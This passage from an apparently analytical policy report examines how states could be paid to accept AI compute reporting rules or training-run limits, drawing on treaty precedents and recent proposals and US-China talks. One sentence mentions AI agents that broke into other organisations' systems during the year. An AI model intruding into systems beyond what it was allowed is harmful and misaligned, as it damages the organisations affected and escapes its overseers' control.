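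Barrett notes that if countries choose one after another whether to sign, the first to choose stay out and the last ones sign. In the example, the first three can decline because they know that the final two will need each other. This is a reason to negotiate first with the indispensable countries, and not to let them announce early that they will stay out. For compute rules, the clause that triggers obligations could count compute as well as countries, so that ratification by many states without frontier developers wouldn't bind the few that have them.

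### If only a few states matter

Nearly two hundred countries emit carbon, but far fewer can host frontier training. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues that even climate negotiators would do better to talk only to the twenty or so largest emitters. The argument is stronger for compute, and the smaller number of countries makes some of the results above less discouraging. In Hoel and Schneider's example, all countries join if there are no more than eight, with or without payments.

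In Nordhaus's simplest model, the average carbon price that countries choose without an agreement, as a fraction of the ideal price, equals the sum of the squares of their shares of the world economy. Ten equal countries would set a price at 10% of the ideal, and two equal countries would set it at 50%. This assumes that each country suffers harm in proportion to its size. Two states that hosted all frontier training but would suffer only a small part of a global catastrophe would do much less than this formula implies.

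Large states may still act on the danger alone. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues discuss a possible "privileged group", whose members have enough resources and enough to gain that they provide a shared benefit whatever others do. They warn that uncoordinated decisions by great powers could also intensify a race and undo part of that benefit.

If only two of the five countries in the example can host large runs, the stable coalition of two already covers every run, and no runs can move to the other three countries because they lack the chips. But the agreement needs both hosts, so each can demand a large payment. Suppose that a limit costs a host 7 instead of 4. A host gets −1 if both keep the limit and 3 if it alone breaks the limit, so each needs a payment of just over 4. The three countries without frontier training gain 6 each from the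 two limits, so together they can cover the total of just over 8.

Free-riding then becomes a problem among the payers. Two of the three could pay 4 each and still gain 2, so the third would rather contribute nothing and keep its 6. A fund for paying the hosts would therefore need its own minimum-participation clause, or some way to exclude countries that don't contribute.

A country benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe whether or not it joins the coalition, but states that supply chips can refuse to sell to it if it stays out. If all the suppliers are members, they can penalize countries that stay out and stop training runs from moving there. A supplier outside the coalition could undo this by selling to excluded buyers at higher prices, so it may be worth more as a member than several states that have no developers or chip industry. A supplier that joins will lose sales, and the other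 members may have to compensate it.

This advantage could shrink as excluded countries build their own chip industries and better algorithms enable more states to carry out dangerous training runs. An agreement among the current hosts and suppliers would therefore need terms for admitting newcomers. Paying newcomers generously to stop would give more states a reason to build large clusters. Offering access to shared models or chips to states that join before they reach the threshold would instead reward early restraint.

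## What past agreements that paid states show

Governments have paid one another for restraint before. Four well-known cases are a treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, a treaty on nuclear weapons, a deal between the United States and North Korea, and Norway's payments to Brazil for clearing less forest. In each case, something besides the payment also pushed the recipient towards restraint, such as a threat, a cheap alternative or a promise of protection, so it is hard to tell how much difference the payment made.

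### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries bound themselves first. They consumed 88% of CFCs, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010). Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person could delay their cuts by ten years. The treaty recognised that these countries would need money but didn't specify how much or who would provide it.

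This was not enough for most of them. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) reports that Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world to have joined by the time of the London negotiations. China and India, which were forecast to account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008, stayed out. China proposed that industrialised countries finance a fund and supply substitutes free of charge. Its bargaining position was strong because those countries had already committed to cuts that growth in China and India could cancel out. In the running example, too, a leader that binds itself before discussing money can face a demand for up to 26 instead of 10.

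In London in 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost to developing countries of switching from ozone-depleting chemicals to other chemicals and processes. It mostly pays for projects rather than giving governments cash. Much of the money buys equipment and expertise from companies in the donor countries, which gave those companies a reason to support the fund. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its committee, and a contested decision needs a majority of each group.

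The Multilateral Fund's own table gives a budget of $160 million for the first three years, while the *Decision XXXVII/6 Replenishment Task Force Report* (2026), by the protocol's expert panel, TEAP, gives $240 million. The difference matches the $80 million that donors had offered to add if China and India joined, which both did. Pfluger says they signed on successive days in June 1990, while DeSombre says India followed China in 1992. They agreed to join at the London meeting in June 1990, but the UN's treaty records date China's accession to June 1991 and India's to June 1992.

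The Montreal Protocol combined payments with trade restrictions on non-members. *Article 4* (Ozone Secretariat) required members to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members starting in January 1990, and exports to them starting in January 1993. The British think tank Policy Exchange, in *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), considers credible sanctions the most important reason for the treaty's success, and notes that members never had to use them. DeSombre doubts that sanctions would have brought in China and India, because countries that make their own CFCs don't need to import them, and the two could have supplied a rival trading bloc. Pfluger considers the payments the dominant factor but thinks the threat of sanctions helped, especially with India.

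The dates don't show whether the fund or the export ban led India to join, since it joined after the fund existed but six months before the ban. China's industries offer better evidence. Its refrigerator makers exported a lot and needed access to foreign markets, while its foam makers sold mostly at home and had no foreign customers pressing them to change. Pfluger credits the fund with getting the foam makers to switch, so the payment seems to have influenced producers that trade pressure couldn't.

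The rules on CFCs helped create the substitutes that then kept the bill for developing countries low. DeSombre shows that the treaty was not easy because substitutes already existed, as people often say. DuPont, the main American producer, had stopped looking for most substitutes around 1980 and started again only in 1986, when international rules looked likely. Two years later it was announcing competitively priced substitutes for some uses. Many others cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, until an American tax roughly tripled the price of many of the old chemicals.

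A training-run limit has no such substitute. The closest equivalent is a more efficient algorithm, but that would let developers get around the limit without removing the danger, whereas a new refrigerant removed the harm.

**Paying for what countries had just built.** Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries could legally increase their consumption of CFCs until July 1999, when it was capped at their 1995–1997 average. Consuming more in those years raised a country's cap, and the protocol's fund would probably pay for the phase-out. In 1996, China asked the fund for money to convert one plant making halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, while it was building others. The fund's committee responded by requiring proof that a country's total consumption would fall, and it refused to pay for closing plants built after August 1995. A fund that paid states to shut down large computing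 clusters would need a similar cut-off date, preferably announced before negotiations began.

The parties also used the money to get information. In 1994, they decided that a developing country would lose its special treatment if it failed to report its baseline consumption within a year of having its national plan approved. A compute rule could easily copy this by requiring a country to report its clusters before it receives anything.

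**Compliance and results.** The treaty relies mainly on what governments report about themselves. Smuggling was common in the 1990s, when industry estimates suggested that up to 20% of CFCs in use might have come from the black market. But scientists can measure these gases in the air, which makes systematic false reporting risky. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes a gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, an industrial by-product. Air sampling can't detect AI training runs, so an agreement on compute would lack this check.

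The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, and KT Press reports that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. By December 2025, the treaty's Multilateral Fund had approved $4.38 billion for projects in 144 countries, according to TEAP.

In 2016, the parties extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but don't harm ozone. Donors' new contributions reached a record $525.6 million for 2024–2026, according to TEAP. Experts estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported during the parties' meeting in November 2026. But the parties agreed on only $695 million, of which $360 million is new money, according to allAfrica. That is less new money than in any three-year period since 1994, by TEAP's figures. Recipients can't count on the fund because the parties renegotiate it every three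 years, and they have sometimes slowed their phase-outs in response. Malaysia said in 1999 that it would delay its phase-out of CFCs until more money was available.

The Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening its limits may be the most useful part to copy. Two-thirds of the parties, including majorities of both rich and developing countries, can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers. The change binds every party six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it. The parties used this procedure to replace a 50% cut in the main CFCs by 1999 with a complete phase-out by 1996 for rich countries. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, but a state that doesn't ratify counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical. A compute agreement could use the faster procedure to change its threshold and amendments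 to add new kinds of obligations.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970, and nearly every state has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive civilian nuclear help in return. This help comes in kind, as reactors, fuel and training, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and partly through separate deals with supplier countries. The treaty also commits the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.

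The nuclear powers kept their weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they didn't lead by example. But the ratification terms protected the other states, because the treaty bound no one until the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it. These terms combined a minimum number of ratifications with a list of states that had to ratify.

IAEA inspectors check that members don't divert nuclear material to weapons. At first they concentrated on sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member, had run a large secret weapons programme. A further agreement, available since 1997, gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that choose to accept it.

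Stafford and Trager regard the treaty as a success. Observers at the start of the nuclear age expected dozens of nuclear powers within a couple of decades. About forty countries can build the weapons, and nine have. Stafford and Trager say civilian help appears to have been important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine, but acknowledge that alliances also mattered.

Both examples are mixed evidence on whether paying states works. Egypt ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981, two years after it made peace with Israel and began receiving large amounts of American aid. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for reactor fuel, American money for dismantling, and assurances about its borders from Russia, Britain and the United States. It also lacked the codes to launch most of the missiles. Russia has since invaded Ukraine twice,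 so a state considering a similar bargain today would presumably value assurances less and ask for more of the other benefits.

Civilian nuclear help probably mattered little to some of the most capable states. West Germany and Japan could have built weapons, but they were under American protection. South Korea started a weapons programme in the 1970s and dropped it under American pressure, including the threat of losing that protection. Most other members had no plans to build a bomb, so they gave up no weapons programme in return for the help.

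The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises civilian nuclear help to states that forgo nuclear weapons, but that help trains people and builds facilities that a weapons programme can use. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India wasn't a member of the treaty, but the technology works the same way for members. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the critics whom Stafford and Trager cite, found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they also faced military threats.

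Nicholas Miller disputed this in 2017, finding that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to acquire weapons. He argued that such programmes make a country easier to watch and give it more to lose from sanctions. Matthew Kroenig's work suggests that the risk of proliferation depends largely on what the supplier shares. He found that help with sensitive technology, such as plants for separating plutonium or enriching uranium, makes proliferation much more likely.

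If this distinction is right, chips are a worrying form of payment for a training-run limit, because the recipient can use them for a forbidden run. Providing access to a finished model is more like selling electricity from a reactor that the supplier still controls.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1993, after inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, it announced that it would leave the treaty. In October 1994 it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, in which it promised to freeze its small reactor at Yongbyon, stop building two larger ones and close the plant that extracted plutonium from used fuel.

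In return, North Korea was to receive two light-water reactors, which are less convenient for making weapons material, with a target date of 2003. Until the first reactor was running, it would also get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. A consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan was to deliver both. South Korea agreed to pay most of the reactors' cost of about $4.6 billion, and the United States paid for most of the oil.

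North Korea acted first by stopping the plants within weeks, and IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor them. The main payment would come last, because North Korea had to satisfy inspectors about its past activities before the key reactor parts arrived. Holding back the largest payment should discourage cheating, but nobody had put the money in escrow, so North Korea had to trust three governments to keep funding the project for a decade.

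The project soon fell behind. Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won Congress weeks after the signing, and oil deliveries were often late. North Korea also caused delays by sending a submarine into South Korean waters in 1996 and firing a rocket over Japan in 1998. Workers did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002.

That October, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which is another route to a bomb. North Korea denied having admitted it. The consortium stopped its oil shipments, and within weeks North Korea restarted its plants and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

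Explanations for the collapse differ. John Bolton, a senior State Department official at the time, thought that North Korea had cheated and that the agreement should end. Leon Sigal, who has written extensively about the negotiations, argues that Washington was slow to keep its promises and that North Korea responded in kind. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited Yongbyon several times. He takes the enrichment programme seriously, but argues in his 2023 book that abandoning the freeze over it was a mistake because the plutonium programme was much closer to producing bombs.

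These explanations may all be partly right. A government that doubts it will receive the final payment has a reason to keep another route open, and when the payer discovers this, it has a reason to withhold the payment. This can happen even if neither side was dishonest from the start.

It is just as hard to say why the freeze began. In June 1994, the United States was preparing to seek UN sanctions and had considered bombing Yongbyon. The agreement also promised better relations and formal assurances that the United States would not threaten or use nuclear weapons. North Korea was therefore responding to more than the offer of oil and reactors. Still, the freeze held for eight years. By most estimates, the frozen plants could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs in that time.

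Inspectors at Yongbyon could confirm the plutonium freeze but could not detect uranium enrichment elsewhere. A limit on training compute could fail in the same way if developers advanced their models by means that inspectors weren't monitoring, such as better algorithms or much heavier use of inference.

### Norway's forest payments to Brazil

In 2008, Brazil set up the Amazon Fund, and Norway promised it up to $1 billion. To earn the money, Brazil had to keep deforestation in the Amazon below its average for an earlier ten-year period. Norway paid afterwards, at $5 for each tonne of carbon dioxide emissions avoided. Brazil's development bank then spent the money on projects inside the country. By 2019, Norway had paid about $1.2 billion and was by far the largest donor.

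Brazil cut annual forest clearing from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 12,900 in 2008, before Norway's payments began, so the payments can't explain that part of the fall. In 2012 the figure was 4,600. Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2015) estimated that Brazil's own conservation policies prevented about half of the clearing that would otherwise have taken place from 2005 to 2009. Lower prices for farm products also reduced clearing in those years.

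The size of the payment is another reason for doubt. In 2009, clearing was about 12,000 square kilometres below the baseline. That reduction would have been worth about $2.2 billion at $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide, using the fund's early assumption of 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare. This is more than twice Norway's whole pledge, so saving another hectare would not have earned Brazil more money. Norway may have rewarded a policy and made it easier to defend at home, but it didn't pay for each hectare as the formula suggests.

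Evidence from Guyana, a smaller country that made a similar agreement with Norway in 2009, is more encouraging. Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019) estimated that Guyana lost about 35% less tree cover during the programme than it would have without the payments, and found that losses rose after the programme ended. The payments were much larger relative to Guyana's economy, which may be why they had a clearer effect.

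Compliance was unusually easy to check. Brazil's space agency measures clearing from satellite images every year and publishes the results. Because the recipient was measuring its own performance, it could have tried to falsify the results. In August 2019, President Bolsonaro's government dismissed the agency's director after a dispute over figures showing that clearing was rising. But the government had little to gain from falsifying the record, because anyone with access to satellite images could make their own estimate.

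In August 2019, Norway suspended its payments to Brazil's Amazon Fund because President Bolsonaro's government had dissolved the committees that ran it. The suspension didn't change his policy, and forest clearing in the Brazilian Amazon reached about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021. President Lula revived the fund when he took office in January 2023, and Norway resumed its support. Clearing then fell to about 6,300 square kilometres in 2024. Since Lula also strengthened enforcement, the change of government explains the fall better than Norway's money does.

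Norway lost little by stopping payments because it had paid only for reductions already achieved, and it could resume without renegotiating from scratch. Payment after performance would suit a reporting rule, since a missing report is easy to notice and a country can start filing again. It would suit a training-run limit less well, because one forbidden run could do harm that later compliance would not undo.

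### How these cases compare with compute rules

The table compares the cases on four features that seem to matter most for compute rules. The entries are judgements.

| | Can others see a breach? | Cost of restraint | States whose participation matters | Military value of what they give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal Protocol** | Fairly well, through trade records and air measurements | Low once substitutes existed | A few dozen producers and large users | Almost none |
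| **NPT** | Well at declared sites, poorly elsewhere | Low for most, high for states with dangerous neighbours | About forty | Very high |
| **Agreed Framework** | Well at Yongbyon, poorly elsewhere | High | One recipient and three main payers | Very high |
| **Norway and Brazil** | Very well, by satellite | Moderate, and mostly borne by farmers and ranchers | Two | None |
| **Compute reporting rule** | Fairly well for large clusters | Low | A handful | Low |
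| **Training-run limit** | Clusters fairly well, what runs on them less well | High | A handful | Possibly very high |

We can't infer from these cases how often payments work, because they are famous cases in which the parties reached an agreement, and offers that governments refused are much harder to find. The results also depend on when one assesses them. In 2001 the Agreed Framework was a troubled agreement that had stopped plutonium production for seven years, and by 2006 it was a failure. With only four cases that differ in almost every respect, we also can't isolate the effect of any one feature.

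Past agreements are useful for checking particular designs. A compute reporting rule looks most like the Montreal Protocol, which used a modest fund and trade restrictions to bring in countries that saw the problem as somebody else's. A reporting rule would cost even less, so paying for staff and filing systems might be enough to bring in a poorer country.

A training-run limit would involve about as few important states as the Agreed Framework did, but the training runs it restricted could have as much military value as nuclear weapons. In both nuclear cases, payment was combined with protection or threats, and it probably would not have been enough alone. The United States could protect South Korea and threaten North Korea because it was much stronger than either. Neither the United States nor China could so easily protect or threaten the other.

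The payers in all four cases were also richer than the recipients, and none of them paid the world's leader in a technology to stop advancing. These cases offer no precedent for a country behind in AI compensating the leader for accepting a limit.

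## Judging current proposals for AI

A negotiator can ask the same seven questions about any proposed agreement on compute: what the rule requires, who gives up most, who pays, what form the payment takes, who moves first, what inspectors check, and what happens to a party that breaks the rule. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme uses trade restrictions to address several of these. Four more recent proposals rely on a cap, a trigger, access to chips, and a share of AI's benefits.

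### A cap led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the strictest rule of the four. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above about 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, according to Haydn Belfield in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. That is twenty times the proposed limit. Companies could keep running their existing models.

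To enforce the cap, members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. If each chip sustained 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a hidden cluster of 16 would reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about four years.

The draft's most controversial feature is that it also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today with 10^22 FLOP in just over four years, and a training run of that size needs no approval. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to find out what researchers were doing. Scher and colleagues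 think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that governments should stop AI development well before it becomes dangerous because nobody can predict which model will be dangerous. Stopping early would also make the agreement less intrusive, because once a model that could cause a catastrophe exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train next. This advantage may already be shrinking. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems this year caused no catastrophe, but a freeze on training would not have stopped people from using the models that powered them.

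A country could also break out of the agreement quickly, because the chips would still exist. The 35,000 chips that the United States approved for each of two Gulf companies could complete a run a hundred times larger than the cap in about a month. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and their supply chain might lengthen the time needed for a breakout to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI, and they trust inspectors and determined governments to stop a breakout in time.

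The hardest problem is getting the United States to sign. It would give up its chance of a decisive lead, and the inducements in the draft, such as security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, are meant for countries that join later. American companies could still sell access to their existing models, but that probably isn't enough to persuade a government that believes it is winning. China may dislike the draft's governing council, which would begin with only two members. In September, China's foreign ministry said the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

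Scher and colleagues concede that neither power was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding stricter ones as leaders come to understand the danger. In the running example, this means waiting for both governments to put c above 16. But if the stages took three years, better algorithms would cut the compute needed for a given model by a factor of 27, and the thresholds would have to fall accordingly.

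### A treaty that pauses development only if tests look bad

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would not initially stop any training. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

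Unlike the conditional commitments described earlier, the pause in this treaty depends on evidence of danger rather than on what other governments do. Governments that doubt the danger can therefore sign more easily, because they can expect that the pause will never happen.

It also reduces the side payment needed to bring in a country that is ahead. In an earlier example, the leader lost 5 by accepting a limit outright. If the leader thinks the chance that the institutes will ever order a pause is one in ten, it expects to lose only 0.5, so its rival would have to offer only a tenth as much. Scholefield and colleagues also argue that governments could begin with measures that are ready now and adapt the rest as research improves.

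But the trigger only postpones the difficult choice. When the institutes order a pause, a government that still estimates c at 10 will gain by ignoring the order. It will obey without being paid only if the evidence behind the order raises its estimate of c above 16.

Current tests may be too weak to show whether a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's score, and that the UK's institute says its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. They also discuss Righetti's argument that such tests are better at ruling danger out than at proving it. A model that can't answer biology questions probably can't help an amateur make a weapon, but even one that answers them may not be much help.

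Righetti proposes starting from the results that would persuade policymakers and working backwards to a practical test, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a biological weapon with a model's help. This would suit a treaty well, since governments could agree in advance on the results that would trigger a pause. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe. If developers can't, as seems likely with today's tests, they would have to stop development. The treaty would then work much like a training-run limit, and the leader would want the full compensation for such a limit.

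Scher and colleagues object to any plan that puts off a pause, because developers might train a dangerous model before a test revealed the danger. Scholefield and colleagues can partly answer this objection because their proposed audits would cover security and management as well as models. Auditors can find that a laboratory is careless before anyone knows what its next model can do.

### Chips for countries that regulate

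Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international AI agency would monitor whether countries oversee frontier training to an agreed standard, and only countries it certified could import the most advanced chips. Companies would at first only have to notify their government before a large training run, but might later need its approval.

Each advanced chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would randomly check whether it was still where it should be. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A late response might mean that the chip was busy with an unreported training run, and auditors could notice the delay without seeing what the chip was computing.

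The scheme's side payment is permission to buy chips, which costs exporting countries no public money. Belfield points out that each export-controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A few governments could therefore enforce the agreement, as long as large training runs still need these chips. Belfield expects they will, and estimates that a run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP and 5 gigawatts of power. But he acknowledges that the case for his scheme would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

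A ban on imports is least effective against the two countries that matter most. Other countries cannot easily cut off the United States, because its companies design the leading chips. Belfield partly addresses this by proposing that governments also make their own companies' access to chips conditional on compliance, but the US government would still be enforcing the rule against itself.

China already faces restrictions on the best chips and is making its own. President Trump acknowledged on 20 November that China would develop such chips if the United States refused to supply them, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Belfield says institutions like these could take years or decades to build, and permission to buy American chips may be worth much less to China by then.

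Beijing might also see the scheme as a club formed against it. On 16 November, a reporter asked its foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The ministry replied that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面's *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). A chip agreement with public standards that China could meet would be easier to defend against this charge than one whose members chose whom to admit.

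### Sharing the benefits of AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes payments that governments could attach to a rule, but doesn't propose a particular rule. Countries with frontier developers could share resources for building AI, such as computing power and data. They could also share access to finished systems or part of the money AI earns. Some supporters of benefit sharing want to reduce poverty or help countries depend less on foreign technology. Others want to encourage other countries to cooperate, for example by giving access only to those that follow safety protocols.

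At its best, this bargain would help poorer countries gain from AI and reduce the risk for everyone. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with things that are useful and fairly safe to share, such as basic digital infrastructure, while governments discuss more ambitious sharing. Even a country with no frontier developers could offer something valuable in return, such as help enforcing export controls.

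They also list five problems with their idea. Sharing might be unnecessary because markets already spread AI widely, or might fail because the countries involved want different things. It could give more actors dangerous capabilities or speed up an AI race. Leading states may be reluctant to share anything of strategic value, and a powerful state could use the benefits to coerce a weaker one.

Several of these problems make benefit sharing a poor side payment. If people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, a promise of access is worth little more than a discount. The safest benefits are also often the hardest to withdraw. After a breach, a donor can cut off computing power more easily than it can take back a power line or a fibre-optic cable, but sharing computing power carries more risk. Donors could reduce this problem by building infrastructure in stages and paying for each stage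 only after the recipient has kept the rule for a while.

Sharing money between rivals could do more to support a training-run limit than sharing it with poorer countries. In the running example, with c at 10, suppose both countries agree that the winner will give 20 to the loser. The winner then gets 80 instead of 100, and the loser gets 40 instead of 20. The expected payoff from breaking the limit alone falls from 66 to 58, while each country's expected payoff if both keep the limit stays at 60. The payment makes winning less attractive, which turns the dilemma into a coordination game.

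The winner has to pay after it has won, and it might then refuse. Dennis and colleagues mention shares in AI companies as one way to distribute the proceeds. If each country held shares in the other's developers from the start, the loser would not have to wait for the winner to send money. But a government willing to break a treaty might also seize a rival's shares, and legislatures might not allow such holdings.

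### The four proposals compared

The entries on who gives up most and who moves first are judgements.

| | Draft agreement from MIRI | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Secure Chips Agreement | Benefit sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What rule?** | No runs above 10^24 FLOP, approval above 10^22, limits on research | Audits above a compute threshold, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | National oversight that meets an international standard | Any safety rule that donors attach |
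| **Who gives up most?** | The United States | The country whose developers have to pause | Importers that don't want to regulate | Countries with frontier developers |
| **Who pays?** | Founding members | Nobody, in the outline | Chip exporters | Countries with frontier developers, and their companies |
| **In what form?** | Security benefits and use of AI infrastructure | – | Permission to buy advanced chips | Resources, access to AI or money |
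| **Who moves first?** | The United States and China together | Countries that already have safety institutes | The United States and its allies | The donors |
| **What do inspectors check?** | Where chips are, what they run, and what researchers work on | Models, security and management | National regimes, data centres and chips | Whether recipients follow the safety rule |
| **What follows a breach?** | Sanctions and visa bans, then action to disrupt the project | The institutes can pause development | No more advanced chips | Donors withhold whatever they still can |

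None of the four proposals, as outlined, compensates the leading country for accepting a limit. This may not matter for reporting and audits, which place little burden on the leader. But the leader would have to be frightened enough to sign a cap without payment.

The proposals could also fill one another's gaps. Benefit sharing, which has no rule of its own, could supply the payments missing from the outline of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which does have a rule. If a country could lose its access to chips by ignoring a pause, importers would have more reason to obey the safety institutes' orders, but the United States would not. A combined agreement would still need the United States and China, so what they are willing to discuss matters more than how well the proposals fit together.

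### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

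Later that week, after President Xi visited Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council said "in November 2026" (both quoted in the trade site ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the visit produced no formal AI agreement.

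On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen. He expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. According to China's official account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement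 released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

None of these statements mentions compute reporting, training-run limits or payments. They also don't describe a separate session of the dialogue in November, so the presidents' meeting may have been the promised exchange. Officials may have discussed more in private. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

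The two sides have announced measures that require them to give up little. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition". Governments can make such a promise without paying each other, but it is weak evidence that they would accept a limit on training. The incident channel could be more useful. If the two countries ever adopted limits that lapsed automatically after a breach, they could use the channel to clear up false alarms before either limit lapsed.

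Holding the first AI talks alongside trade negotiations could make side payments easier to arrange, because the same officials can offer something in return. The United States and China have already agreed on a framework for tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, so they have some experience of trading equal concessions. But linking the two exposes the AI talks to trade disputes, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

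### Chip controls without an offer

The United States tightened its chip controls as the dialogue was starting. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. American suppliers now need a licence to sell such chips to data centres that would give Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*, a report by Holos Ameryky, VOA's Ukrainian service.

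If each chip sustained 10^15 FLOP per second, as in the earlier calculation for the Gulf sales, 330 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 35 days. The American government therefore already restricts China's access to roughly the amount of compute needed to break the cap in MIRI's draft within a few weeks.

The new rule also restricts renting chips elsewhere, which a ban on chip imports alone would still allow. But the restrictions depend on who the customer is, regardless of how its government oversees AI. Nothing in the reported rule would let China regain access by adopting reporting requirements or a limit on training runs. The rule includes Belfield's penalty without his offer, so it gives China a reason to build its own chips but doesn't reward it for regulating AI.

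The United States also lets China buy some chips without any public condition about training. It allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, for example, according to VOA. Trump told Fox News that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Selling chips for money alone leaves the United States with less to offer if it later wants to trade them for a Chinese compute rule.

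China's foreign ministry said the November rule broke agreements between the two countries and threatened to respond. The dispute could make later promises harder to believe. A government that expects its rival to change the terms just before a summit will want a deposit or a written guarantee before it gives anything up.

### Whether the two powers would accept an enforceable agreement

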